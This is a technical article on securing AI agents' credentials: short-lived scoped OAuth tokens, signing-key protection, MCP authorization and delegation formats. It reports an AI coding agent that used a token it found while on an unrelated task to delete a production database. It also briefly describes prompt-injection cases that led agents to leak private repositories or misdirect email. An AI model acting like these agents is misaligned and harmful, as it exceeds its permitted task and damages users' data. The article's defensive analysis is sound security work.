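# Short-lived scoped tokens and hardware-protected signing keys for AI agents

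## Tokens, scopes and signing keys: what an agent needs to reach an API

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step of a task and the software around the model carries it out, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending a message. Many of these steps go through an API (application programming interface), the part of a service that other programs call. The service must check who is calling and what the caller may do, so the agent presents a credential.

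That credential is often a standing secret, such as an API key pasted into a file, that keeps working until someone revokes the key. An access token can do the same job. A separate service issues the token for one API and a short list of actions, and it expires within minutes. The issuer digitally signs each token with a private signing key. Operators therefore have to protect both the agent's token and the issuer's key. Losing the key is far worse than losing a token, because anyone who can use the key can make valid tokens.

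### One request

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise last month's customer complaints, which are available through a company's ticket API. The user signs in and agrees that the agent may read tickets. The agent then requests a token that covers this API and this permission from the authorization server, which checks policy and issues tokens. The agent attaches the token to its call, and the ticket API, acting as the verifier, checks it before returning any data. These roles come from OAuth 2.0, the standard framework for letting a program act on a user's behalf at a service without giving it the user's password.

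In a conventional application, the code that decides on a call usually also holds the credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that with agents, the user, the model that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be separate parties. A valid token presented to the ticket API therefore shows that the authorization server let this agent read tickets for this user, but not that the user wanted this particular ticket opened.

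Most tokens of this kind are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A key-bound token works only if the sender also proves that it holds a particular private key. A common format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, a string of three encoded parts: a header, a set of fields called claims, and a signature. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, the internet standard for access tokens in this format, includes the following example, shown here decoded, with web addresses and the serial number shortened and times converted to dates.

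| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| typ (header) | at+JWT | This is an access token, as opposed to a sign-in token |
| alg (header) | RS256 | The signature algorithm |
| kid (header) | RjEwOwOA | Key identifier: which of the issuer's keys made the signature |
| iss | authorization-server.example.com | Issuer: the authorization server |
| sub | 5ba552d67 | Subject: the user for whom the program acts |
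| client_id | s6BhdRkqt3 | The program that requested the token, here the agent |
| aud | rs.example.com | Audience: the one service that may accept the token |
| scope | openid profile reademail | The permitted actions |
| iat | 13 April 2021, 22:48 UTC | Time of issue |
| exp | 15 December 2021, 00:41 UTC | Expiry |
| jti | dbe3…91c4 | A serial number for this token alone |

A token's audience confines it to one service, and its scope limits what the agent may do there. Bertocci requires every permission in the scope to have a meaning for the service in the audience, so that a "read" permission for one API cannot be mistaken for a "read" permission at another. When an agent acts on its own behalf rather than a user's, the token's subject is the agent. An agent that needs to reach a second service can trade its token for one with a different audience, which is called token exchange.

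This example token is valid for 245 days. The standard requires an expiry time but sets no upper limit, so an organisation can adopt JWTs throughout and still give its agents credentials that last most of a year. The token's lifetime is a policy choice. To issue a ten-minute token, the authorization server has to set the expiry 600 seconds after the time of issue.

### How a verifier checks a token offline

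A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The issuer keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who asks. To sign a token, the issuer runs the header and claims through an algorithm with the private key and appends the resulting signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the header and claims. If a thief changes one character of the scope, the check fails, and the thief cannot compute a valid signature without the private key. Signing does not hide the token's contents, so anyone who holds an unencrypted token can read all of it.

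The issuer publishes its public keys at a fixed address as a JSON Web Key Set (JWKS). A verifier downloads the set, keeps a copy and uses the key identifier in each token to find the right key. Bertocci requires the verifier to check that the token's type is that of an access token, the issuer matches exactly, the audience includes the verifier, the signature is valid, and the token has not expired. The verifier may allow some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes.

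No step in that list involves a call to the authorization server, so people call the check offline. It is fast, works when the API and the issuer belong to different companies, and keeps working while the issuer is down.

Offline checking alone can't detect that a token has been cancelled. Suppose the authorization server issues a ten-minute token at 10:00 and an administrator withdraws the agent's access at 10:02. The token's signature is still valid and its expiry is still 10:10, so the ticket API will accept it for eight more minutes. A verifier can avoid this by checking every token with the issuer, or by keeping a list of cancelled serial numbers that the issuer distributes. Either remedy brings back some of the traffic and dependence on the issuer that offline checking was meant to remove.

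Offline checking also makes theft of the signing key more damaging, because a verifier cannot tell a token that the authorization server issued from one that a thief signed with the same key. Bertocci warns that using separate keys for sign-in tokens and access tokens does not contain the damage, because verifiers cannot know which published key is meant for which purpose and so accept signatures from any of them. A thief who steals either key can therefore forge both kinds of token.

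Issuers can keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that creates and uses keys inside itself and does not reveal them. A program sends the module some data and gets back a signature. With a key management service (KMS), a cloud provider stores the key, usually in HSMs, and performs operations with it on request over a network. Both stop a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who takes over a program with permission to request signatures can still request them until the owner withdraws that permission.

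Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one, while revoking it means making it stop working before it expires. An engineer who creates a new API key and moves every program over to it has rotated the key, but a thief's copy of the old key still works until someone deletes that key. In a routine rotation of a signing key, the issuer first adds the new public key to its published set, then starts signing with the new private key, and removes the old public key only after the last token signed with the old private key has expired. If the private key is stolen, the issuer must remove its public key at once. Each verifier will then reject all tokens signed with the stolen key, both legitimate and forged, but only after it has fetched the updated set.

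### What a stolen token is worth

A stolen token works until it expires or its owner detects the theft and cancels it, whichever comes first.

useful life = min(remaining lifetime, time to detect and cancel)

Verifiers that check a token offline will accept it until it expires, even if it has been cancelled, unless news of the cancellation reaches them. A fresh ten-minute token checked this way can therefore keep working for up to ten minutes after it is cancelled, while a fresh 90-day API key stops working as soon as it is deleted if the service looks it up in its own database on every call.

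| Owner detects and cancels after | Useful life of the 90-day key | Useful life of the 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| 30 days | 30 days | 10 minutes |
| Never | 90 days | 10 minutes |

If nobody notices the theft, a stolen key gives the thief access for 12,960 times as long as a stolen token. A token stolen at a random moment works for another five minutes on average, plus any leeway the verifier allows. The top row shows the opposite result, because an owner who reacts within five minutes is better off with the key, though very few owners react that quickly.

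In practice, many keys stay in use for far longer than 90 days. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) covers 10,616 Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys that had leaked publicly between August 2022 and August 2026. On 10 August 2026, 88% of them still worked. The median working key was five years old, and its owner had never rotated it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern for credentials in general. The company, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, re-tested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says teams leave old credentials in place because they have copied them into build systems, container images and several repositories, so replacing them takes a lot of work and might break something.

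A short lifetime is a much weaker defence against a thief who uses the token immediately. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security writer hrbrmstr (2026) describes putting decoy AWS credentials on honeypots, servers that exist only to attract attackers. Over six days, six machines stole 53 of these credentials and, within ten seconds of taking each one, tried to use it to call an AI model. If tokens lasted ten minutes and thefts fell at random across that time, a token would expire before this thief used it in about one theft in sixty.

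An attacker can also complete an intrusion within ten minutes. On 28 November 2025, researchers at the security company Sysdig watched an attacker use credentials from a public storage folder to gain full administrator rights over a company's AWS environment. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* gives the time as eight minutes. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, the attacker compromised 19 AWS identities along the way.

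Someone with an administrator's credential can usually create new ones, after which the expiry of the first no longer matters. Expiry also does little to stop a thief who controls the machine on which the agent runs, or who has stolen a refresh token, the longer-lived credential that a program uses to obtain access tokens. Either thief can request a new access token whenever the last one expires, for as long as they control the machine or the refresh token remains valid. For example, someone who steals a ten-minute access token and the 90-day refresh token behind it can keep renewing their access for 90 days.

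### What sets agents apart

Ordinary services also carry tokens, which organisations have protected for years, but agents determine their calls differently. According to Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), programmers of conventional systems fix in code which component calls which, and keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its sequence of calls while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material, so whoever grants the permissions often cannot list in advance which ones the task will need.

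*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) names three properties of agents that make bearer secrets riskier with them than with human developers. Agents read untrusted text as part of their work, and that text can contain instructions that the model follows (prompt injection). They start subprocesses that their own safeguards do not observe. They also act at machine speed, with no person checking each step.

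One of the incidents that Ganesan collects shows that an attacker may not need to steal a token to benefit from it. In 2025 a malicious issue (a public bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository that the user could reach, and a ten-minute token with the same scope would have allowed the same attack. In another case from that year, malicious versions of Nx, a software package, ran on 1,079 developers' machines and collected 2,349 credentials, partly by starting the AI command-line tools they found there and setting them to search for secrets. Short token lifetimes would have helped in this case, since tokens that expire in minutes leave little on a disk worth collecting. Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they don't show how often each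 one occurs.

An agent can misuse a token even when no attacker is involved. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). According to the hosting company Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent was working on an unrelated task when it found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine. It sent a single command to Railway's API, which deleted the storage volume immediately. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, giving the user time to cancel. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

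Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or a single environment within a project, but the token the agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which scope to pick, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. A narrower scope or a shorter lifetime might have prevented the deletion. A token for a different project would have failed the audience or scope check, and a ten-minute token left over from an earlier job would have expired before the agent found it. Detection could not have helped, because nobody cancels a credential within nine seconds.

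### How agents hold credentials today

The best figures on current practice concern servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives a model access to a tool or data source, usually using a credential for the service behind it. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey by the security company Astrix, found that 88% of servers need credentials. About 53% use static API keys or personal access tokens (long-lived credentials that stand in for a user's password), and 8.5% use OAuth.

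Astrix ran a range of GitHub searches, each limited to 1,000 results and sorted by popularity, and collected 5,205 repositories. It then had a language model read each repository's README, the file that explains what the software does and how to set it up. About 30% did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages appear to describe some 3,600 servers rather than the 5,205 that later papers quote. For a further 26.4%, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not tell which kind. If all of those used OAuth, its share would rise to about 35%, still well below that of static keys. The survey is also more than a year old, favours popular projects, covers only what setup instructions specify, and excludes what companies run in private. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight, but none of these limitations overturns the finding that static keys are more common than OAuth.

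Skverer also found that 79% of the API keys reach the server through environment variables, which are named values that an operating system gives a program when it starts. Every subprocess inherits these variables by default, so any script the agent runs, including one from a malicious package, can read a key stored in the agent's environment.

GitGuardian counts secrets that have already leaked. The company scanned about 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in 2025, leaving out repositories with extreme leak rates. This is close to a full count of public GitHub, although it depends on software to recognise secrets. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets that year, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were credentials for AI services, a rise of 81%. It also found 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for MCP servers and confirmed that 2,117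 of them worked, which is a minimum because it cannot test many kinds of credential. The count also excludes private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitors, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

Carelessness explains only part of this. GitGuardian notes that setup guides for popular MCP servers tell users to type the key straight into the configuration file, and that the guides for the Postgres database show the full connection string with user name and password. People who follow these instructions and then share the project publish the key with it. MCP gained support for OAuth in March 2025, which lets servers obtain short-lived, limited tokens. But according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many of the services behind those servers do not support OAuth, so even with better guides, a long-lived API key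 may be the only credential the user can get.

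## The Model Context Protocol: issuing a token for one API

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI agents a common way to find and call tools. An MCP server offers a set of tools, such as "list events" or "send message", each with a description that a language model can read. The software around the model acts as the MCP client and sends the server a tool's name and arguments. The server does the work itself or calls another company's API, then returns the result. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, four times as often as at the start of the year.

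The specification uses dates as version names. The current version, 2026-07-28, is the fifth. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, plan the next for 30 March 2027. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may lag behind the changes, so an operator has to check which version a server implements before relying on its protections.

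The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow its rules, while those that communicate through a local program's standard input and output should take their credentials from environment variables. The rules change little for local servers, and many remote servers have not followed them. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication.

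### From a refused request to a token

When an agent calls a calendar vendor's MCP server for the first time without a token, the server rejects the request with HTTP status code 401 and gives the address of a metadata document. The server should also name the scope that the request needs, such as "calendar.read". The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that issue tokens for this MCP server. It then fetches the chosen authorization server's own metadata to learn where to send the user to sign in and where to get tokens. This lets an agent use a service without anyone configuring its sign-in addresses in advance.

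The client also needs an identifier that the authorization server recognises. MCP now prefers this to be a web address from which the authorization server can download a description of the client. Next, the client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves access. The authorization server then redirects the browser to the client with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

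Two checks protect the authorization code. With PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the client generates a secret before opening the browser and sends only a hash of it. The client reveals the secret when it redeems the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to stop if the authorization server does not advertise PKCE support. The client also records which authorization server it chose and compares that with the issuer name returned with the code. Otherwise, a malicious authorization server could trick the client into handing over a code from a legitimate one. The release notes by Model Context Protocol (2026) list the issuer check among the July changes, along with a rule that a client may not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.

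The client specifies the token's audience in the resource parameter, which holds the address of the MCP server it intends to call. It must include this parameter both when it sends the user to the browser and when it redeems the code, even if the authorization server doesn't support it. The MCP server must reject any token that does not identify it as the intended recipient. If the authorization server ignores the parameter and issues a token for no particular audience, an MCP server that follows the rules will refuse it, but one that skips the check will accept it and may also accept tokens for other services.

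### Why a server may not pass the token on

An MCP server often needs to call a second API. For instance, the calendar server might look up free meeting rooms through a booking company's API. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to that API. The server must instead act as an OAuth client and get a separate token from the booking company's authorization server.

The calendar server could forward the agent's token to the booking API only if that API accepted tokens meant for the calendar server. Any other server that received such a token, or any thief who found one in a log, could then use it at the booking API. With one token per service, a thief who steals the agent's token from the calendar server can access only the calendar.

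But the calendar server still holds a credential for the booking API. In Astrix's survey, such credentials were far more often static keys than OAuth tokens. An agent can therefore present a ten-minute token to an MCP server that calls other APIs with a five-year-old key, and an attacker who breaks into the server can steal that key.

A server that connects agents to another company's API can also become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for an attacker. This can happen when the server uses one fixed client identifier for all the agents it serves. The other company may skip its consent page because the user has already approved that identifier, even if an attacker's client started the new request. MCP therefore requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding the user to the other company.

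### How scopes grow

Under MCP, clients should request only the scopes they need, starting with the scope in the server's refusal. If the refusal contains no scope, the client should request everything on the server's list of supported scopes. The agent's first token is then only as narrow as that list, which server developers are supposed to keep to the minimum for basic functions.

When an agent tries something its token does not cover, the server returns status 403 and the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. This saves the user from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but permissions accumulate. An agent that reads a calendar all morning and creates one event at noon will keep write access all afternoon, unless its client goes back to a smaller set of scopes. Short token lifetimes don't prevent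 this, because each new token can have the same wide scope as the last.

### The enterprise route

Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap* that MCP authorization still assumes a person who approves access in a browser. That works for someone connecting a personal assistant to one calendar. But a company with 2,000 employees and 30 MCP servers would need up to 60,000 separate approvals, and its security team would have no single place to see or withdraw them.

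*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced a stable extension on 18 June 2026 that lets a company's identity provider decide which agents may reach which servers. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are among its adopters. The extension relies on a signed JWT called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. The agent can exchange an ID-JAG for an access token, but the API does not accept the ID-JAG itself.

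The process has four steps:

1. The user signs in to the agent through the company's identity provider, which gives the agent an identity assertion, a signed statement of who the user is.
2. The agent sends the assertion back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG for a particular API. The identity provider checks the company's policy and either issues one or refuses.
3. The agent presents the ID-JAG to the API's own authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
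4. The agent calls the API with the access token.

In their draft standard, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, leave the last decision to the API's authorization server. It already trusts the identity provider to sign users in, and now also accepts its word that the company permits the access. But it may still grant less than the ID-JAG allows, or nothing. The agent therefore ends up with at most the permissions that appear in all three places:

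granted scope = requested scope ∩ company policy ∩ API policy

Products have begun to support this. Anthropic tells developers of connectors for its Claude assistant that their users won't see a browser redirect or a consent screen. Atlassian offers the API side in a private beta, in which it validates the company's assertion and then issues its own scoped tokens.

The standard is unfinished. The ID-JAG draft belongs to the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Version 04 is dated 21 May 2026 and was due to expire on 22 November, because such drafts lapse after six months unless replaced. No newer version had appeared by late October. The more general specification beneath it, for carrying identity from one organisation's systems to another's, is further along. The IETF (2026) took final comments on it until 11 May, and *Web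 Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, the working group's list, shows a version 14 from 2 June. IETF records also list implementations by Keycloak, Ping Identity, Okta and Auth0. A company can use the enterprise route today, but it should expect details to change.

### Five minutes with one calendar

Lena works at Acme and asks a scheduling agent to find a free hour on her work calendar. The agent only needs to read that calendar. The calendar vendor gives each calendar its own address, so the agent can name Lena's in the resource parameter. Lena has already signed in, and the agent holds her identity assertion. It makes two requests, shown here with shortened addresses and type names.

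| Parameter | First request, to Acme's identity provider | Second request, to the vendor's authorization server |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | token-exchange | jwt-bearer |
| requested_token_type | id-jag | |
| audience | auth.calendar.example | |
| resource | api.calendar.example/lena-work | |
| scope | calendar.read | |
| subject_token | Lena's identity assertion | |
| subject_token_type | id_token | |
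| assertion | | The ID-JAG from the first request |
| Client authentication | The agent's credential at Acme | The agent's credential at the vendor |

Acme's identity provider checks that it issued the assertion to this agent and that its policy lets the agent read calendars for Lena. The vendor's authorization server then checks the ID-JAG's type, signature and expiry, that the audience is itself, and that the client in the ID-JAG is the one making the request. Finally it finds Lena's account in its own records. The two requests produce these claims:

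| Claim | ID-JAG | Access token |
|---|---|---|
| typ (header) | oauth-id-jag+jwt | at+jwt |
| iss | login.acme.example | auth.calendar.example |
| sub | u-4471 (Lena at Acme) | 90213 (Lena at the vendor) |
| aud | auth.calendar.example | api.calendar.example/lena-work |
| resource | api.calendar.example/lena-work | |
| client_id | scheduler.example | scheduler.example |
| scope | calendar.read | calendar.read |
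| iat | 09:00:00 | 09:00:02 |
| exp | 09:01:00 | 09:05:02 |
| jti | 7c1e | b204 |

The vendor chose the access token's five-minute lifetime, and Acme controls only the lifetime of the ID-JAG. The draft allows the agent to present the same ID-JAG again while it is valid, instead of using a refresh token. If the agent does so at 09:00:59, it gets a second access token that works until 09:05:59.

longest access per policy check = lifetime of the ID-JAG + lifetime of the access token

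Here that comes to six minutes. To enforce exactly five, the vendor would have to count from when Acme issued the ID-JAG. The agent may also ask Acme for a new ID-JAG while Lena's identity assertion is valid, which lasts an hour in the draft's example. So a long task can continue through repeated requests, and the five minutes limit how long access continues after Acme decides to withdraw it.

The draft's example for AI agents is far less strict. It gives the ID-JAG a lifetime of five minutes in one place and one minute in another, and the access token 86,400 seconds, a full day. These values are only illustrative, but developers tend to copy examples. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all MCP clients. With day-long access tokens, revocation immediately stops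 only the issuing of new ID-JAGs. An access token the agent already holds can keep working for up to a day unless the vendor cancels it too. A company that wants prompt revocation should ask its vendors how long their access tokens last.

Parecki and colleagues recommend the route only for agents that can keep their own credential secret, such as those running on a company's server. An agent that thousands of people install on their laptops usually can't keep one secret, so it should send each user through the browser.

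### A weakness in the audience field

Both routes depend on a correct audience field. In 2025 researchers published a way to put a wrong value into it, which they called audience injection. It affects clients that prove their identity to an authorization server by signing a short statement with a private key. The statement has an audience of its own, so that a server receiving it can't use it to pose as the client elsewhere.

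Older standards let clients fill this field with an address supplied by the authorization server, such as the address for collecting tokens. A malicious authorization server could supply an honest server's address instead. The client would then sign a statement meant for the honest server but send it to the malicious one, whose operator could use it to impersonate the client at the honest server. The attack works without stealing a key or breaking a signature. Agents that discover authorization servers as they run are more exposed than programs with a fixed list, because any new MCP server can direct them to a malicious authorization server.

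The fix is to allow only one value in the field, the authorization server's own issuer identifier. IETF's *WG Last Call* (2025) invited comments until 1 December 2025 on a document that makes this change to the OAuth standards, and the document had reached version 11 by late April 2026. The ID-JAG draft already has an equivalent rule. The audience must contain exactly one entry, the identifier of the API's authorization server, and that server must reject anything else.

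### Who is acting?

Lena's token identifies her and the client that requested it, scheduler.example. The calendar vendor can't tell from the token which agent running inside that client made the call, or whether Lena clicked a button herself.

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token names only the user, and the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. In delegation, the token still names the user as its subject but also has an "act" claim (short for actor) that names whoever is acting for the user. If Lena's scheduling agent asks a room-booking agent for help, the claims could look like this:

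```
"sub": "lena",
"act": { "sub": "room-booking-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent" } }
```

The outer actor is making the call, and the inner actor is the agent that came before it. Under the standard, services are to base their decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The record is still useful after an incident. If an agent deletes Lena's meetings, delegation tokens show which agent did it, whereas impersonation tokens leave a log that makes it look as if Lena did.

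The ID-JAG draft permits an "act" claim but does not define how to check one. An agent may send a second token that identifies the actor, and the identity provider may ignore it. Parecki and colleagues warn that if this is handled incorrectly, a client could combine a user's valid token with an unrelated actor's token and obtain an ID-JAG that overstates what the actor may do. They also warn against using the client identifier as a substitute. For now, companies that want reliable delegation records across vendors have to agree on the details themselves.

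### Narrowing authority for a second agent

The scheduling agent has a token that lets it read Lena's calendar for five minutes. The room-booking agent only needs to see when she is free on Tuesday. If the scheduling agent shared its token, the room-booking agent would get the same access to her calendar.

In OAuth, the first agent, or the second with the first's approval, asks an issuer for a new token with less authority. The issuer applies its policy again, and the request identifies the second agent to it. If the second agent needs an API behind a different authorization server, the ID-JAG draft forbids reusing the old ID-JAG and requires a new one or some other mechanism. Each hand-over requires a network request and an issuer that is available and supports the narrower scope. Soria Parra and Delimarsky list narrower authority for sub-agents as future work in MCP.

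Alternatively, the agent that holds the credential can narrow it without contacting anyone. A JWT does not allow this, because any change breaks the issuer's signature. Researchers at Google and elsewhere published a format in 2014 that does, and named it the macaroon. It uses HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret root key K and chains one HMAC for each restriction:

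```
T0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 5120")
T1 = HMAC(T0, "calendar = lena-work")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "action = read")
T3 = HMAC(T2, "day = Tuesday")
```

The scheduling agent holds the identifier, the first two restrictions and T2. To give the second agent narrower authority, it adds a third restriction, "day = Tuesday", and computes T3 from it using T2 as the key. It then passes on the identifier, the three restrictions and T3, but not T2. The second agent can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't remove "day = Tuesday" without T2, and finding T2 from T3 would mean reversing HMAC. Adding "action = write" would not help either, because the calendar API requires every restriction to hold. The API, which knows K, recomputes the chain from the beginning, compares the result with T3 and then checks each restriction.

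However, the verifier needs K, and anyone with K can make a macaroon for any purpose. This matters little if one company runs both the issuer and the API. But Prakash points out that when several companies need to verify the same macaroon, each of them could forge macaroons.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, from March 2026, replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. For a call with no further delegation, it uses an ordinary signed JWT. For chains of agents, it uses Biscuit, an existing token format to which each holder can append a signed block. The first block records who started the task, the permissions, a spending limit, the maximum number of delegations and the expiry time. Each agent that delegates adds a block with the name of the next agent, the reduced permissions and the purpose, and signs it with its own key. A verifier rejects the whole chain if any block grants more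 permissions than the one before it. The last agent can add a block recording the result and the cost.

In Prakash's measurements, checking a single-call token took 0.049 milliseconds in the Rust version and 0.189 in the Python version. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, so a chain of five adds less than two kilobytes, and checking one took under a millisecond. In a working system of several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of a total time that works out to about 2.7 seconds, so speed is no reason to avoid this kind of token.

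The implementation rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which fell into six categories. Only the chained format caught attacks in two of them, exceeding the permitted number of hand-overs and evading the audit record. Prakash designed both the protocol and the tests, so the results show that the software enforces its own rules but reveal little about attacks Prakash didn't anticipate. OAuth's token exchange can record the chain of delegation in nested "act" claims, so Prakash's argument that it leaves no record is too strong. The real gaps in token exchange are that issuers may leave the claim out and that a holder can't narrow a JWT alone.

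Holder-side narrowing also has a drawback that these measurements do not capture. The issuer is not told about the second agent, so it cannot refuse the hand-over and has no list of agents to cut off later. That may be acceptable for a well-understood division of work inside one company, but a hand-over to an outside agent is a better case for a fresh token exchange.

### "Send email" does not say which email

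All these methods control which permissions a token contains, but critics object that the permissions themselves are too vague. Suppose Lena asks an agent to email the minutes of a meeting to her team, and the agent gets a token with the scope "send email". If the minutes contain a hidden instruction to forward them to a competitor, and the model follows it, the token is as valid for that email as for the one Lena wanted, because the audience and scope are correct and the token has not expired.

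*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the access-control company Permit.io, argues that in MCP generally, OAuth handles delegated access, but deciding whether a particular action should run requires a policy check beyond scopes. Permit.io sells such checks, but the argument holds regardless, because a scope is a word or two with no field for a recipient.

MCP leaves some room for finer control. The July version requires clients to put the tool's name in a header of each request, so a gateway in front of the server can allow "search" and block "send message" without reading the rest of the request. The header does not show the tool's arguments, which include the recipient. A server may also choose which scope to require after reading the arguments, so it could require a separate permission for recipients outside the company. That would stop the competitor's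 copy unless the agent already had the permission from an earlier task.

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) allow much more detail. Instead of a scope, or alongside it, the client sends a list of structured objects called authorization details. Each has a type and can have standard fields for actions, locations and kinds of data, as well as fields that the API's developers define. For Lena's email, such an object could be:

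```
{ "type": "email_send",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["team@acme.example"],
  "max_messages": 1 }
```

An email API that enforces these details would refuse to send anything to the competitor. The ID-JAG draft supports these details at both steps, and both the identity provider and the API's authorization server can remove or tighten them. Structured permissions could also have limited the damage in the 2025 GitHub case, in which a malicious issue led an agent to publish private repositories. A token for only the repository where the user was working would not have given the agent access to the others.

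Adoption is one obstacle. The MCP authorization chapter builds on ten standards and drafts, and RFC 9396 is not among them. Each API's developers also have to define their own types and get support for them added to every authorization server involved. Deciding what to put in the fields is harder, because an agent often doesn't know at the start whom it will need to write to. If it fills in the recipient halfway through the task, the hidden instruction may already have changed its plan, and someone else then has to notice the wrong address. In the browser route, Lena can do so if she reads the consent page. The enterprise route has no consent page, and the identity provider can apply only general rules such as "no outside recipients", which would not catch an agent that sent the minutes to the wrong team within Acme.

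Transaction tokens, described in another draft from the OAuth working group, are used after a request has arrived. A large service may pass one request through a dozen internal programs, each of which needs a record of who started it and why. The first program exchanges the incoming access token for a short-lived signed token that records the user, the purpose and the important parameters, and the others pass this token along unchanged. If Lena's request reaches the email service with "team@acme.example" in the signed record, and a compromised program further down the chain substitutes another address, the other programs can detect the change. A version for agents adds fields for the agent and for the person or organisation behind it.

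These tokens work only inside one organisation's systems, and Prakash notes that they don't reduce permissions from one step to the next. They also record the agent's request unchanged, so if the model chose the competitor's address before making the request, every program in the chain will receive a correctly signed record of the wrong recipient.

Neither mechanism usefully restricts the text of the message. An authorization detail could contain a hash of the exact text, but only once the text exists, and someone would still have to judge whether the text was what Lena wanted. For actions that are hard to undo, a server can ask her to confirm. In the July version of MCP, the server can answer a tool call with a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached. The database company Supabase intends to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. The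 server has to rely on the client to show the question to a person and return the real answer, and the method fails when an agent works overnight with nobody there to reply.

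## Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak and temporary credentials for one dataset

The large datasets that agents read usually sit in cloud storage, where any program with the right credential can fetch the files. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a September 2023 report by the security company Wiz, describes a credential that gave far too much access. AI researchers at Microsoft had released image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. The link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data.

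That data included backups of two employees' computers, containing passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) confirmed the leak and described the two as former employees. It concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Microsoft did not mention the passwords, so it is unclear whether any still worked.

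The link also gave full control of the files, not just read access, so anyone who found it could have deleted or replaced them. Wiz points out that the models were in a format that can run code when loaded. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in them for other researchers to download.

The researchers published a link in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021 they extended it to 6 October 2051, presumably because people still needed the models and a 30-year link would avoid another renewal. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later.

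Microsoft could have acted sooner. Its scanner for leaked secrets in its own public repositories had already found this link, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. It has since fixed that fault, and the detection it provides to GitHub now also covers storage links with excessive permissions or lifetimes.

### Why the link was hard to control

The link contained a shared access signature (SAS), a token that Azure users attach to a web address to share stored files. The token lists the permissions and expiry date and ends with a signature. The creator's software computes this signature, an HMAC like the one in a macaroon, with a secret key that Azure Storage also holds.

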